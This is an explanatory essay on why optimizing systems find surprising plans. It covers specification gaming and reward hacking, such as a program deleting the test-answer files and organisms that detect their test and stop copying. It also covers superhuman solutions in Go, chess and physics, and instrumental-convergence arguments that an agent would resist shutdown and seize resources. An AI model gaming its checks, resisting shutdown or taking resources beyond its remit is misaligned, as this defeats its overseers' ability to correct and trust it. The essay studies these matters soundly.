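In one story that Lehman and colleagues collected, a search for optical systems found a design twice as good as those an earlier study had identified as probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The specification didn't limit thickness, presumably because no lens maker would have considered a lens that thick.

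*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical model of this effect. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of the attributes. The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective has fallen to its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the state would not be final.

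They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective, because those are easier to measure. The table works through this example with an invented starting point and a minimum of 0 for each attribute.

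| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's objective rises throughout, but the total value rises from 16 to 20 and then falls below 16. Someone who checked only the early results would conclude that the system worked well.

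The first theorem doesn't by itself imply that people lose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can grow without limit under two further conditions. Any change to the world, taken far enough, must become either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far. In the table, the minimum of 0 keeps the loss small.

The theorem also assumes that lowering any attribute frees resources for the others. Repainting a firm's lorries purple would not speed up its deliveries, so a planner whose objective ignores colour has no reason to choose an extreme one. Russell's "often" is therefore accurate, because a planner has reason to push an omitted variable to an extreme only when doing so helps with the objective.

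One might hope to avoid extremes by asking for an ordinary amount of something instead of as much as possible. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, considers an AI that should make 15 widgets and loses points equal to the square of any error. If *v* is the number of widgets, its expected score is

−(variance of *v*) − (mean of *v* − 15)².

A factory that averages exactly 15 widgets with a variance of 4 scores −4. Reducing the variance to 0.01 would raise the score to −0.01, so the AI has a reason to build spare capacity or take control of its suppliers. *Edge instantiation*, a page on the same site, describes a similar agent that has to fill a cauldron. The agent builds copies of itself to refill the cauldron repeatedly, because this raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Both examples assume that the agent gains more from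 the extra control than it loses. In the cauldron example, the gain is only 0.09 percentage points, so even a small penalty in the agent's objective would stop it from building the copies.

### Facts that people lack

A plan can also look strange because it relies on something the observer doesn't know. Adrian Thompson used digital evolution to configure a reprogrammable chip so that it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, the search produced a circuit that did this perfectly. Thompson then disabled the elements that were not connected to the main circuit, expecting no effect, but the circuit's performance got worse. It relied on some subtle electromagnetic coupling between parts that a designer would have treated as separate. The search could favour circuits that benefited from this coupling without anyone having discovered it beforehand.

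Babak Hodjat's team had a similar experience with software. Their system evolved a set of rules for forwarding an input signal, but the set seemed too small for the job. The team suspected a fault in the scoring, so they tested every possible case, and the rules handled all of them correctly. The solution relied partly on the order in which the software evaluated its rules.

Hodjat's team could understand the compact solution once they learned one fact about their own software. Understanding other plans requires facts that are much harder to supply. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. To recognize the device as a way to cool a room, this reader would need to know, among other things, that a fluid absorbs heat as it evaporates.

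When a plan relies on facts nobody knows, the agent's owner can't tell when it will stop working. Thompson's circuit, for example, worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on quirks in how that one chip was made.

### Habits, taste and embarrassment

People sometimes know about a good plan and still avoid it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Libratus, a program that beat top professional poker players in 2017. Noam Brown, who led the team behind it, recalls that people facing a $100 pot would usually bet between $25 and $100, or perhaps $150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Its opponents could spend five minutes deciding whether it was bluffing, even when they held the second-best possible hand. Many good players had avoided making such bets because weak players make them for no reason. Professionals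 have since adopted them, so the earlier reluctance seems to have been habit rather than considered judgement.

Some habits are so natural that people don't notice them. A team led by Antoine Cully used a search algorithm to find the fastest way a six-legged robot could walk for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk if no foot ever touched the ground, but the search found a way for it to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows.

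People can also reject a plan that does better on average because they fear a bad result. Meta's program Diplodocus plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players may not talk to one another. When it played Germany, traditionally an army-based power, it built mainly ships and left its border with France weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that experienced players could probably improve their average results by copying this opening. He still doesn't play all of it because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in.

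Dharna and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the program learned to maximize expected reward, while people often give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Suppose one opening scores 60 points half the time and nothing the other half, while another always scores 25. The risky opening averages 30 points, so a program that maximizes expected points will choose it. A person who prefers the safe 25 isn't necessarily making a mistake, because they may value consistency as well as points.

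Agents that learn from people can pick up human habits. Meta's program Cicero plays the ordinary version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in words. It sometimes left an ally's message unanswered, made a move the ally disliked, and then apologized for not seeing the message in time. Zijlstra thinks it made this excuse because people in its training data often do so after a silence. Freedom from habit and embarrassment therefore better explains the strange plans of a program that learned only from scores than those of one that also learned from human conversation.

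### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* means satisfying the stated objective in a way its author did not intend. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when it happens in training by reward. Specification gaming tends to happen because designers check an objective only against the options they can think of. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* takes an example from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who considered an AI that would maximize gains in how well it could compress its sensory data. He expected such an AI to do art and science, which reveal patterns. But an AI with more options could have a device encrypt long streams of 1s and 0s and then reveal the key. The streams would look random until the key arrived and would then compress enormously, so the AI would score much higher than it could by doing science.

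Dharna and colleagues distinguish two overlapping categories. In one, the score itself is wrong. Karl Sims wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, so he scored them on average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that reached a high speed by falling over. GenProg, a program for repairing software, had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

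In the other category, the score is reasonable but the environment has a flaw. In another GenProg task, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which the tests gave it and the other candidates perfect scores. An agent playing the Atari game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves that kept the game on the first level while it continued to add points. This raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

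Some strange solutions can be blamed on either the score or the simulation. When William Punch and some physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search put all the atoms at the same point. The score rewarded this, and the simulated physics allowed it.

A designer who prevents one unwanted solution may get another. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and first scored them on how high their centre of gravity rose. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored them on the height reached by the block that had started lowest. The search now produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air. *Edge instantiation* predicts this pattern, since the best remaining solution may be just as extreme as the one the designer removed.

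Patching often succeeds eventually. The computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The surviving mutants stopped copying whenever they received the test's inputs. He then made the inputs resemble those of the normal environment, but the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment.

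Many of these solutions seem obvious once one has heard them, but Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes events look more predictable than they were. We can't use their survey to estimate how common specification gaming is, because they asked for surprising stories and selected from 90 submissions. Dharna and colleagues report similar behaviour in recent models trained on internet text, so newer methods have not removed the problem.

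### What rules strange plans out

Known physics rules out many strange plans once they have to work outside a simulation. Sims also evolved swimming creatures, and some of them twitched small body parts so fast that errors built up in the simulated physics and pushed them through the water. A real robot couldn't gain energy this way. Unknown physics is harder to reason about, but Yampolskiy quotes an argument based on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of aliens in a universe that seems to have room for many. If faster-than-light travel were possible, their absence would be even harder to explain, so it is weak evidence that even the most capable agents can't travel that fast.

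Chaos limits how far ahead a plan can rely on exact predictions. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. An agent that measured today's weather 1,000 times as accurately as people do could forecast only about 20 days further ahead, because 1,000 is about ten doublings. No realistic improvement in measurement would let the agent plan a delivery around the wind at a certain port next year. It could still plan to respond to the wind on the day, so chaos mainly rules out plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions.

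Cost and time limit how many plans a system can try. If the delivery system has to try each plan for a week to learn its score, a million trials will take more than 19,000 years. In one year it could try 52 unfamiliar plans, and by the earlier calculation the best of them would score about 2.3, well below the best familiar plan's 3.5. Simulations are faster, but their results are only as good as their models. In some problems, failed attempts also give no clue to where a better solution is. Arbital describes a landscape of solutions with one high peak in a perfectly flat valley, where an advanced agent may do no better than a person. Guessing a long random password is like this, because a nearly correct guess looks no better than any other wrong guess.

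An agent's options also depend on what it has access to. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but can be sure that it won't knock over the board. The novice couldn't assume the same of a program that can send emails and spend money.

Other agents narrow the options further, because many plans need their consent. A landlord will reject a lease that loses him money, even an ingenious one that would help with deliveries. Bostrom, in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, suggests that economic rationality would make competing superintelligences predictable in some ways. Competitors may also learn to punish an unusual plan. Diplodocus's German opening depended on France not attacking. Most French players held back because they thought a German fleet was no threat to them, but players who knew the opening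 well might have attacked at once.

Finally, a firm could build ordinary expectations into the objective by telling its planning system to penalize complaints, legal trouble and departures from normal practice. In the search calculation, a penalty of 1.4 standard deviations on every unfamiliar plan would be enough to give the best familiar plan the higher average score. But the firm would also lose the benefit of good unfamiliar plans, so it wouldn't want the penalty to be too large.

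Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two more precise remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant. If its objective also gives the other attributes the same value the person does, whatever raises its score benefits the person too, but people can't list everything they have omitted. The second is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most at that point. In the table, this would mean stopping or changing the objective at the "partway" stage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that these revisions lead to improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too fast for the person to react.

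### Why many of the best plans are dull

In the recommendation example, the best possible state for the designers has all four attributes equal to 5, with none at an extreme. *Natural optima occur in the middle* (2015), a short essay, quotes a rule of thumb from spacecraft design that the optimum is almost always somewhere in the middle, and that engineers should distrust claims that it lies at an extreme. The essay contrasts this rule with linear programming, in which the objective and constraints are all straight-line relationships and there is always an optimal solution at a corner. Russell's warning is compatible with the engineers' rule because, where returns diminish, variables included in the objective tend to settle at moderate values, while variables left out of it can go to extremes.

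Searches that start without human designs often arrive at familiar ones. In the 1990s, Peter Bentley built a system that evolved furniture from random starting designs. He scored the designs on properties such as a flat top, stability under a load and low weight. The system produced several working tables, including ordinary four-legged ones.

Strategies can converge in the same way. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Researchers designed a learning method called LOLA, in which each agent considers how its actions will change what the other learns. To their surprise, the agents arrived at tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy that begins by cooperating and betrays only in response to betrayal. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had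 refined over thousands of years, then later dropped some of them in favour of its own. A prediction that it would play the standard sequences would have been right for part of its training and partly wrong at the end.

Many people have tested the familiar methods, so these methods are better on average (the head start in the search calculation) and their quality is known. Suppose the agent knows the scores of the 100 familiar plans exactly but has to estimate those of the million unfamiliar ones, with errors as large as the real differences between them (a standard deviation of 1). The unfamiliar plan with the highest estimate will have an estimated score of about 6.9 on average, but about half of that is luck. Its real score will average about 3.4, slightly less than the 3.5 of the best familiar plan. An agent that allowed for its errors would choose a familiar plan about half the time,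 compared with 1% of the time if it knew every score exactly. More accurate estimates would lead it to choose unfamiliar plans more often, as in chess or Go, where a program can easily test an odd idea in millions of simulated games.

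## Do people understand superhuman solutions once they see them?

When a planner chooses an unfamiliar plan, its owner may still see why the plan works, but not in cases of strong cognitive uncontainability. *Strong uncontainability*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines these as cases where people who were told an agent's exact strategy still wouldn't expect it to work until they learned further background facts.

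This definition suggests an experiment. Researchers could show experts a solution before anyone tries it, ask how likely it is to work, and then try it. If it works although the experts doubted it, the researchers could tell them the missing facts and ask whether they now see why. If the experts instead approve the solution on sight, they had only failed to think of it. The LessWrong page also raises the more extreme possibility that some solutions could never be explained to people, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

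The answer will vary by domain. Go, chess and experimental physics are good places to look because programs have found solutions there that experts missed.

### Move 37 and its effect on Go

In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it put a stone in an open area on the right side of the board. *Our creative, beautiful, unpredictable machines*, a blog post about the match, describes how Lee left the table while his clock was running, and quotes the commentator Michael Redmond calling the move "a creative move". Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo months earlier, said he had never seen a human play this move, and then called it beautiful. His remark opens *Another one bites the dust* (2016), a forum thread from the same week.

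Part of AlphaGo had learned from human games to predict which moves people play. It put the chance of a human playing this move at one in ten thousand, according to a text by Fan Hui for Google Arts & Culture. Someone choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have been about 30 times more likely to play it. Players' training had steered them away from the move, so they hadn't just overlooked it. Fan Hui writes that it went against all conventional teaching.

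However, the estimate is about what players would choose, and they might recognise a good move that they would never choose. Fan Hui admired move 37 without learning any new fact about the rules of Go. The move is therefore clear evidence that experts can fail to foresee a strong move, but only weak evidence of strong uncontainability. It is also hard to judge how good the move was from AlphaGo's win alone, because AlphaGo made many other moves in that game.

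Fan Hui thought that playing against AlphaGo had made him a better player. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, his world ranking rose from 633 to around 300 by the time of Lee's match. One player's ranking can rise for many reasons, so a larger sample is more informative. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They judged the quality of these moves with a superhuman Go program, generating 58 billion alternative game patterns, about 10,000 for each human move.

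The professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Shin and colleagues also found that players more often made moves that had not occurred in earlier games, and that these novel moves became associated with better decisions. They suggest that the programs prompted players to break with traditional strategies and explore.

A comparison of play before and after a certain date can't rule out other causes, such as better training. The measure of quality also came from a program, so a player who memorised the move a program ranks first would score well whether or not he understood its purpose. Even a novel move may have been prepared at home with a program. The data therefore support the claim that professionals learned to play better from machines, but don't show how much the players understood. Testing their understanding would require giving them positions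 they hadn't prepared.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment in chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They used AlphaZero, a program that learned the game only by playing against itself. They first searched its neural network for concepts, representing each as a pattern of internal activity that helps explain the program's plans. They kept only concepts that contained information missing from human games and that another AI program could learn from examples. They then used positions that illustrated each concept as puzzles, with AlphaZero's own move as the solution.

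The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all grandmasters rated above 2600. Each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then tried a new set based on the same concepts. The paper gives the scores as percentages without matching them to players. The table adds the numbers of puzzles, which follow from the study's design.

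| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

Before the lesson, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move a quarter of the time. Players of similar strength matched the engine Rybka on about 56% of moves in ordinary games, so the moves in these positions were unusually hard to predict.

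In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, which would allow White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces several moves later and still have the better position. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained in detail what it achieved. This player had solved none of the four puzzles for that concept in the first set, but solved two of four in the second.

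Another concept involved giving up material for space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in such a puzzle before the lesson but missed some of the ideas behind it. After the lesson, the player considered AlphaZero's move in a new position and rejected it, because Black had a reply that seemed to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player probably hadn't learned the concept. They also noticed that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the second set and then played something else, so the scores may underestimate how often the players saw the idea.

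The improvement amounts to 11 puzzles out of 52, and the fourth grandmaster solved only one more than before. The second set contained different puzzles and may have been easier. A comparison group that solved both sets without the lesson would have helped to settle this, but the paper doesn't describe one. A more important limitation is that the researchers had already discarded the concepts that another program couldn't learn. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it can't show how many of the rest they could learn.

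Grandmasters also know all the rules of chess, so they had missed some consequences of those rules, not a background fact of the sort in the definition. They could check AlphaZero's reasoning by playing through the moves.

### Designs that physicists found ridiculous

Physicists have had similar experiences with instruments. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects ripples in space-time from events such as black hole collisions by sending laser beams back and forth along two four-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*.

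*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; journal version 2025) describes a computer search for better detectors. With only ten optical elements, there are more than 100 million possible layouts, too many to try one by one. The search therefore used a simulated grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters in which adjusting an element's settings could make it vanish. A program called Urania could then move smoothly from one layout to another in search of higher sensitivity, with penalties to discourage impractical laser power.

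After about 1.5 million processor-hours, Urania found at least 50 designs that were better than Voyager, a next-generation detector designed by people. The comparison was fair because the researchers had first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's parameters for each type of signal. The largest gains in sensitivity over this tuned version ranged from 2.2-fold to 5.3-fold, depending on the type of signal.

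The physicists clearly hadn't foreseen these designs. Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". The team found ways to strip out unnecessary parts, but Adhikari says he would have called even the cleaned-up design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. It took months to work out what one design was doing. The design circulated the light through an extra three-kilometre ring before detection, which probably used a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but nobody had pursued in an experiment.

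Krenn and colleagues explain three of the designs in detail. For the least intuitive one, meant to detect signals from neutron stars that have just merged, they gave up half the sensitivity to get a simpler layout, so the design they can explain is a simplified version of the one that performed best. They also found a more general idea that people could use in their own designs. Most of the designs they examined feed the two arms with separate lasers, whereas LIGO splits a single beam.

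The group's website, Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, claims that the best designs contain "entirely new physics ideas". The paper more cautiously relates them to known effects, and reports that the search generalised one of these in a new way. The paper's version is easier to accept, because Urania scored its designs with a simulator people had written, where a design would have gained nothing by relying on unknown laws of physics. Thompson's evolved circuit, by contrast, ran on a real chip and relied on an electrical effect he hadn't known was there.

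Simulation is also a limited check. When the researchers scored designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania placed narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. When they calculated the heat-related noise in their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities between mirrors, so they had to raise the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimise again. Caltech Experimental Gravity lists other sources of noise that the model still omits, such as the system that keeps the mirrors aligned. A news article, *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*, notes that a few designs could become upgrades to existing detectors, but only after successful testing.

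### An expert who thought the answer was wrong

One design from quantum optics has passed a physical test. Two photons are entangled if they share a single quantum state, even when they are far apart. In the 1990s Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues showed how to entangle two photons that had never interacted, by starting with two entangled pairs and making a joint measurement on one photon from each. When Mario Krenn's student Soren Arlt used a computer to search for the best way to do this, the result looked nothing like Zeilinger's set-up. Krenn told Quanta Magazine, "I was convinced that it must be wrong."

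The program had applied ideas from another area of optics to the task, and the resulting set-up was simpler than Zeilinger's. Krenn's team confirmed with a separate mathematical analysis that it would work. In December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built the set-up and that it worked.

This is close to the experiment that the definition suggests, since an expert saw the exact solution in advance and didn't expect it to succeed. But Krenn and his team changed their minds by doing a calculation with physics they already knew, so experts could verify the solution before anyone built it.

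How quickly people understand a design depends partly on how the program presents it. Scientific American reports that Krenn and his colleagues needed days or even weeks to understand the output of MELVIN, an early program for designing such experiments, but understood the output of its successor, THESEUS, almost immediately. So when people can't follow a machine's solution, presenting it more clearly may solve the problem.

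But machines may produce designs faster than people can study them. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate the slow detector simulator. A search with this network found better designs within hours than the earlier optimiser found in five days. If understanding one design still takes months, most will remain unexplained.

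People can also have good evidence that a solution works without knowing why it does. The physicist Kyle Cranmer and his collaborators used machine learning to find a formula for the density of clumps of dark matter, and it fitted the data better than one devised by people. Cranmer told Quanta that it described the data very well but was "lacking the story about how you get there". Checking and understanding can be even more separate in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Mathematicians can then be confident in the theorem even if none of them can say what the proof's main idea is, though they still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

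### The tenth century and the twentieth

In these cases experts eventually understood at least some of what the machines had found. The main argument for expecting less understanding in other cases comes from history. According to *strong uncontainability*, someone from the tenth century could have suggested clever ways to cool a house, such as diverting a stream through the living room, but couldn't have recognised an air conditioner's blueprint as one. People in the tenth century couldn't have recognised many twentieth-century solutions, even though they had the same kind of brain as the people who found them. We may similarly fail to recognise the solutions of an agent that is cleverer than we are.

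The twentieth century's advantage, however, came from hundreds of years of experiments as well as from thought. A genius in the tenth century would not have had the measurements needed to understand refrigeration. An AI system that starts from published knowledge would likewise have to run experiments to discover new laws, or find laws in existing data that everyone has missed. The example also supports only a limited form of the claim, because a patient teacher could have explained the air conditioner to a person from the tenth century, though not to a chimpanzee.

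The usual reply to the argument is that we now know the relevant laws, especially those of chemistry, much better. That knowledge helps us rule out results, such as turning lead into gold with ordinary reagents, but it helps much less in judging a strange route to a possible result. Every detector that Urania designed obeyed laws the physicists knew, and the designs still looked absurd to them. Knowing the laws did make it possible to simulate a design and later to work out why it performed well.

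The reply is weakest where the laws are poorly known, as in human psychology. The short entry *rich domain* calls a domain rich if people can't search it for all the best strategies and its known workings don't let them easily rule out particular events. Chess on paper meets only the first condition, because the rules state exactly which moves are possible. A chess match between people in a room meets both. The entry *real is rich* lists some of the extra options, such as bribing the referees and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. Evidence that grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero's moves therefore only weakly suggests that they would understand a plan that also involved the referees.

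### Where tests are expensive

Another advantage of games and instrument designs is that people can easily test solutions. Krenn and colleagues say their method should work wherever there is a very large space of designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. The simulator and the objective also make it easy for people to check what the search finds. Many plans for acting in society have neither a simulator like this nor a well-defined objective.

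Suppose the delivery system proposes an unfamiliar way of paying carriers and predicts that it will shorten the average delivery by 0.1 days. Weekly averages already vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 days because of things such as weather and strikes. If the firm compares weeks with the new scheme to weeks without it, it needs about 200 of each for the predicted saving to be twice the standard error of the comparison. That would take nearly eight years, whereas a chess program could play 400 test games in a day.

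Over eight years, the carriers would also learn how the scheme works and change their prices, so the firm would no longer be testing the original plan. And the test would measure only delivery times, so if the scheme slowly drove small carriers out of business, the firm might not find out until it had no other carriers to hire.

A manager who can't run such a test has to judge the plan by the reasons for it. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's calculations useful because they could check each line on a board. Reasons that depend on how carriers will behave in five years are much harder to check, even if every step sounds plausible.

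## Which kinds of means serve almost any goal?

A manager who can't judge how the delivery system pays carriers can still predict some of its behavior. A system that has to speed up deliveries will probably try to get more storage, money and information, and so would one that had to save fuel or sell more umbrellas. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. If it is true, a forecaster may be able to predict the kind of means an agent will use without knowing its goal or its specific plan.

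*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) compares predicting that a superintelligent system will gather resources to predicting that it will win at chess, since each prediction covers a very large class of strategies. The paper offers this comparison in response to the objection that superintelligent systems are inherently too unpredictable for anyone to say anything about what they will do. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to pursue the convergent means, but perhaps in ways that don't occur to us, possibly even by exploiting undiscovered physical phenomena.

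### Two lists of useful means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro listed several tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He called them "drives" because they would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

In a talk on the paper, Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess (Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*). The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this. A better search algorithm would improve every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself. But a careless change to its own code could alter its goal and spoil every later game, so it has a reason to study itself before changing anything.

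Bostrom's list has five items: self-preservation, keeping the same final goal, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, most people have instrumental reasons to fill in their tax returns, but we wouldn't usually say they have a drive to. The table combines the two lists, and its last column is based on Bostrom's qualifications.

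| Means | Why it helps | When the reason is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | The agent can go on working for its goal | The goal lies in the near future, or a copy can take over |
| Keeping the same final goal | A later self with a different goal would stop working for this one | Others will only make deals with an agent that visibly changes its goal |
| Consistent preferences | An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can pay for each swap and end up where it started | Nobody is offering such swaps |
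| Better reasoning and more information | The agent makes better decisions | Reliable experts can advise it more cheaply |
| Better technology and methods | The agent gets more from the same inputs | Developing the technology costs more than it would save |
| More resources | Almost every project needs space, time, matter or energy | The agent can't use them, or rivals already hold them |

There are exceptions in nature too. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He also thinks software that can copy itself may put preserving its goal ahead of keeping any particular machine running. A forecast that a system will stop us from switching off a particular computer is therefore more likely to be wrong than a forecast that it will make sure something carries on its work.

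The reasons in the table are of little help in predicting how an agent would pursue these means. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later restatement of Omohundro's argument, warns that if others have resources, a system will be motivated to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Because resources are useful, an agent has a reason to use any of these five methods. To predict which one it will choose, a forecaster also needs to know the disadvantages each would have for the agent and what else the agent cares about.

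### A class of strategies and the rest

"Almost any goal" is vague. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* makes the thesis more exact in four steps:

1. Find a simple way to divide all the strategies open to an agent into a class X and the rest, not-X.
2. Collect a large set of goals. Arbital suggests all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could score outcomes, leaving out those that would take too much computing power to use.
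3. For each goal, ask whether the best strategy the agent could find falls in X or in not-X.
4. If the answer is X for at least 90% of the goals, call X a convergent instrumental strategy.

Arbital says the 90% threshold is arbitrary. Nobody could work through so many goals, so in practice step 4 relies on judgement. The choice of goals also matters. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so before any filtering about half of the programs in the set are exactly 1,000 bits long. The goals people give to machines would be a tiny part of such a set and need not resemble the rest.

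The third step concerns the *best* strategy because a means can help with a goal and still be a poor choice. In Arbital's example, buying a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco gets you there, which beats staying at home, but another seller charges $400. Anyone who claims that X is convergent therefore has to compare it with the best alternative in not-X, and a critic can challenge the claim by finding an alternative that beats X. Arbital applies this test to the suggestion that trading with people and respecting their property is convergent. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would gain something from trade, but if it could get far more by ignoring property rights, respecting them would not be part of its best strategy.

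Forecasts about a system's means are safer when they cover a broader class of means. A forecast that the system will mine resources with pickaxes could easily be wrong, since another method may work better. It is safer to predict only that the system will acquire resources somehow, because acquiring none is unlikely to be the best way to do much. But the broader forecast also tells us less, since it would be correct even if a delivery system bought only a single roll of packing tape.

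The definition also does not require an agent to value X for its own sake. Nearly everyone on a plane has bought a ticket, but they bought it to travel and may not want another. A chess program usually protects its pawns, but it will sacrifice one whenever that improves its chance of checkmate. So even a well-supported claim of convergence can fail in a particular situation.

### When an agent takes resources it doesn't otherwise care about

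Benson-Tilsen and Soares try to show mathematically when an agent would take resources. Their model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Having more resources makes more actions available, and actions can use up resources or produce them. The agent's utility depends on the final state *s* of every region:

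U = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ).

The agent follows whichever feasible strategy gives the highest total utility. If its utility from a region is the same whatever happens there, it is *indifferent* to that region, and anything it does there is purely instrumental.

The first theorem concerns resources that yield a net gain, such as solar panels that eventually return more energy than it took to make them. If the agent is indifferent to a region and can gain resources there without taking anything its best strategy needs elsewhere, then at least one optimal strategy extracts them. This is a weak result, because leaving the region alone may be optimal too. The second theorem is stronger. If the resources from that region would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, then *every* optimal strategy extracts some of them.

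The third theorem covers an agent that cares about the region to some extent. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of that region. Every optimal strategy still extracts resources there if

value elsewhere with the resources > best value elsewhere without them + Δ.

Suppose the agent can achieve a value of 10 elsewhere without the region's resources and 13 with them. If Δ is 2, the theorem applies, because 13 is more than 10 + 2. If Δ is 4, we can't use the theorem to predict what the agent will do.

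The paper illustrates the model with a "Bit Universe" in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent wants 1s. It can burn any bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Suppose region H starts as 101 and region K as 000, and each 1 in K is worth 1 point. The table shows what the agent does for three different values of a 1 in H.

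| Value of each 1 in H | What happens to H | Final number of 1s in K | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent burns all three bits | 3 | 3 |
| 0.6 | It burns the 0 and keeps both 1s | 2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | It changes the 0 to a 1 | 1 | 7 |

An agent that doesn't care about H strips it of resources, and one that cares a great deal rearranges it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent leaves H alone only if H is already in the state the agent wants. For example, if H had started as 111 and each 1 in it were worth 2 points, the agent would have had no reason to change it. They think it unlikely that an agent's wishes for a region would match those of the people living there.

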